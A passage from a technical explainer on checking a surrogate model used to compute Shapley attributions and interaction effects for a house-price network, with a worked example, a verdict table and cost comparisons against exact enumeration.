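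**Sum check.** The attributions add up to 40,300, and the network's outputs differ by 40,000. The gap of 300 is small compared with the tolerance. A gap of several thousand would have justified rejecting the surrogate without further tests.

**Refits at half and double the radius.** The exact Shapley values depend on the query point and the baseline, not on the noise used in fitting. If the surrogate is adequate, they should barely change when we refit it with noise of 0.05 and 0.2. We keep the baseline and the probes fixed, and also refit at the original radius with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. Suppose the seeds change the attribution of floor area by up to 300, half the radius changes it by 400, and double the radius changes it by 2,900. The original surrogate passes for this house, but the wider one can't fit all of its inputs well at once. We should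 test the surrogate on the coalitions of more distant houses before reusing it for them. A surrogate over coalitions has no radius, so the equivalent test is to refit it with half and double the number of coalitions.

We judge each order of interaction separately. To test the interaction of floor area and location, we draw 25 coalitions of the other eight features and evaluate the network on each coalition with both features present, only one present, and neither present, which takes 100 outputs. We draw the size of each coalition uniformly from zero to eight to match the weights in the interaction index. The same test for a triple takes 200 outputs.

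| Order | Surrogate's value | Estimated error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: floor area | 22,000 | at most 600, standard error 200 | accept |
| 2: floor area and location | 5,000 | 1,800 too high, standard error 260 | reject; the corrected estimate is 3,200 |
| 3: floor area, location and age | 1,500 | 1,700 too high, standard error 370 | reject; the data are consistent with zero |

The owner can report that floor area accounts for about 22,000, but should use the corrected interaction estimate instead of the surrogate's and should not claim a three-way effect.

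With ten features, the fit and all these checks take about 1,100 network outputs, slightly more than the 1,024 that would give exact values of every order, so for a single input it is better to enumerate the coalitions and skip the surrogate. With twenty features, the same procedure takes about 1,900 outputs, while enumeration takes over a million. When one surrogate serves a cohort of ten-feature inputs, the most reliable check is to enumerate all coalitions for a few of them, including the furthest from the centre.
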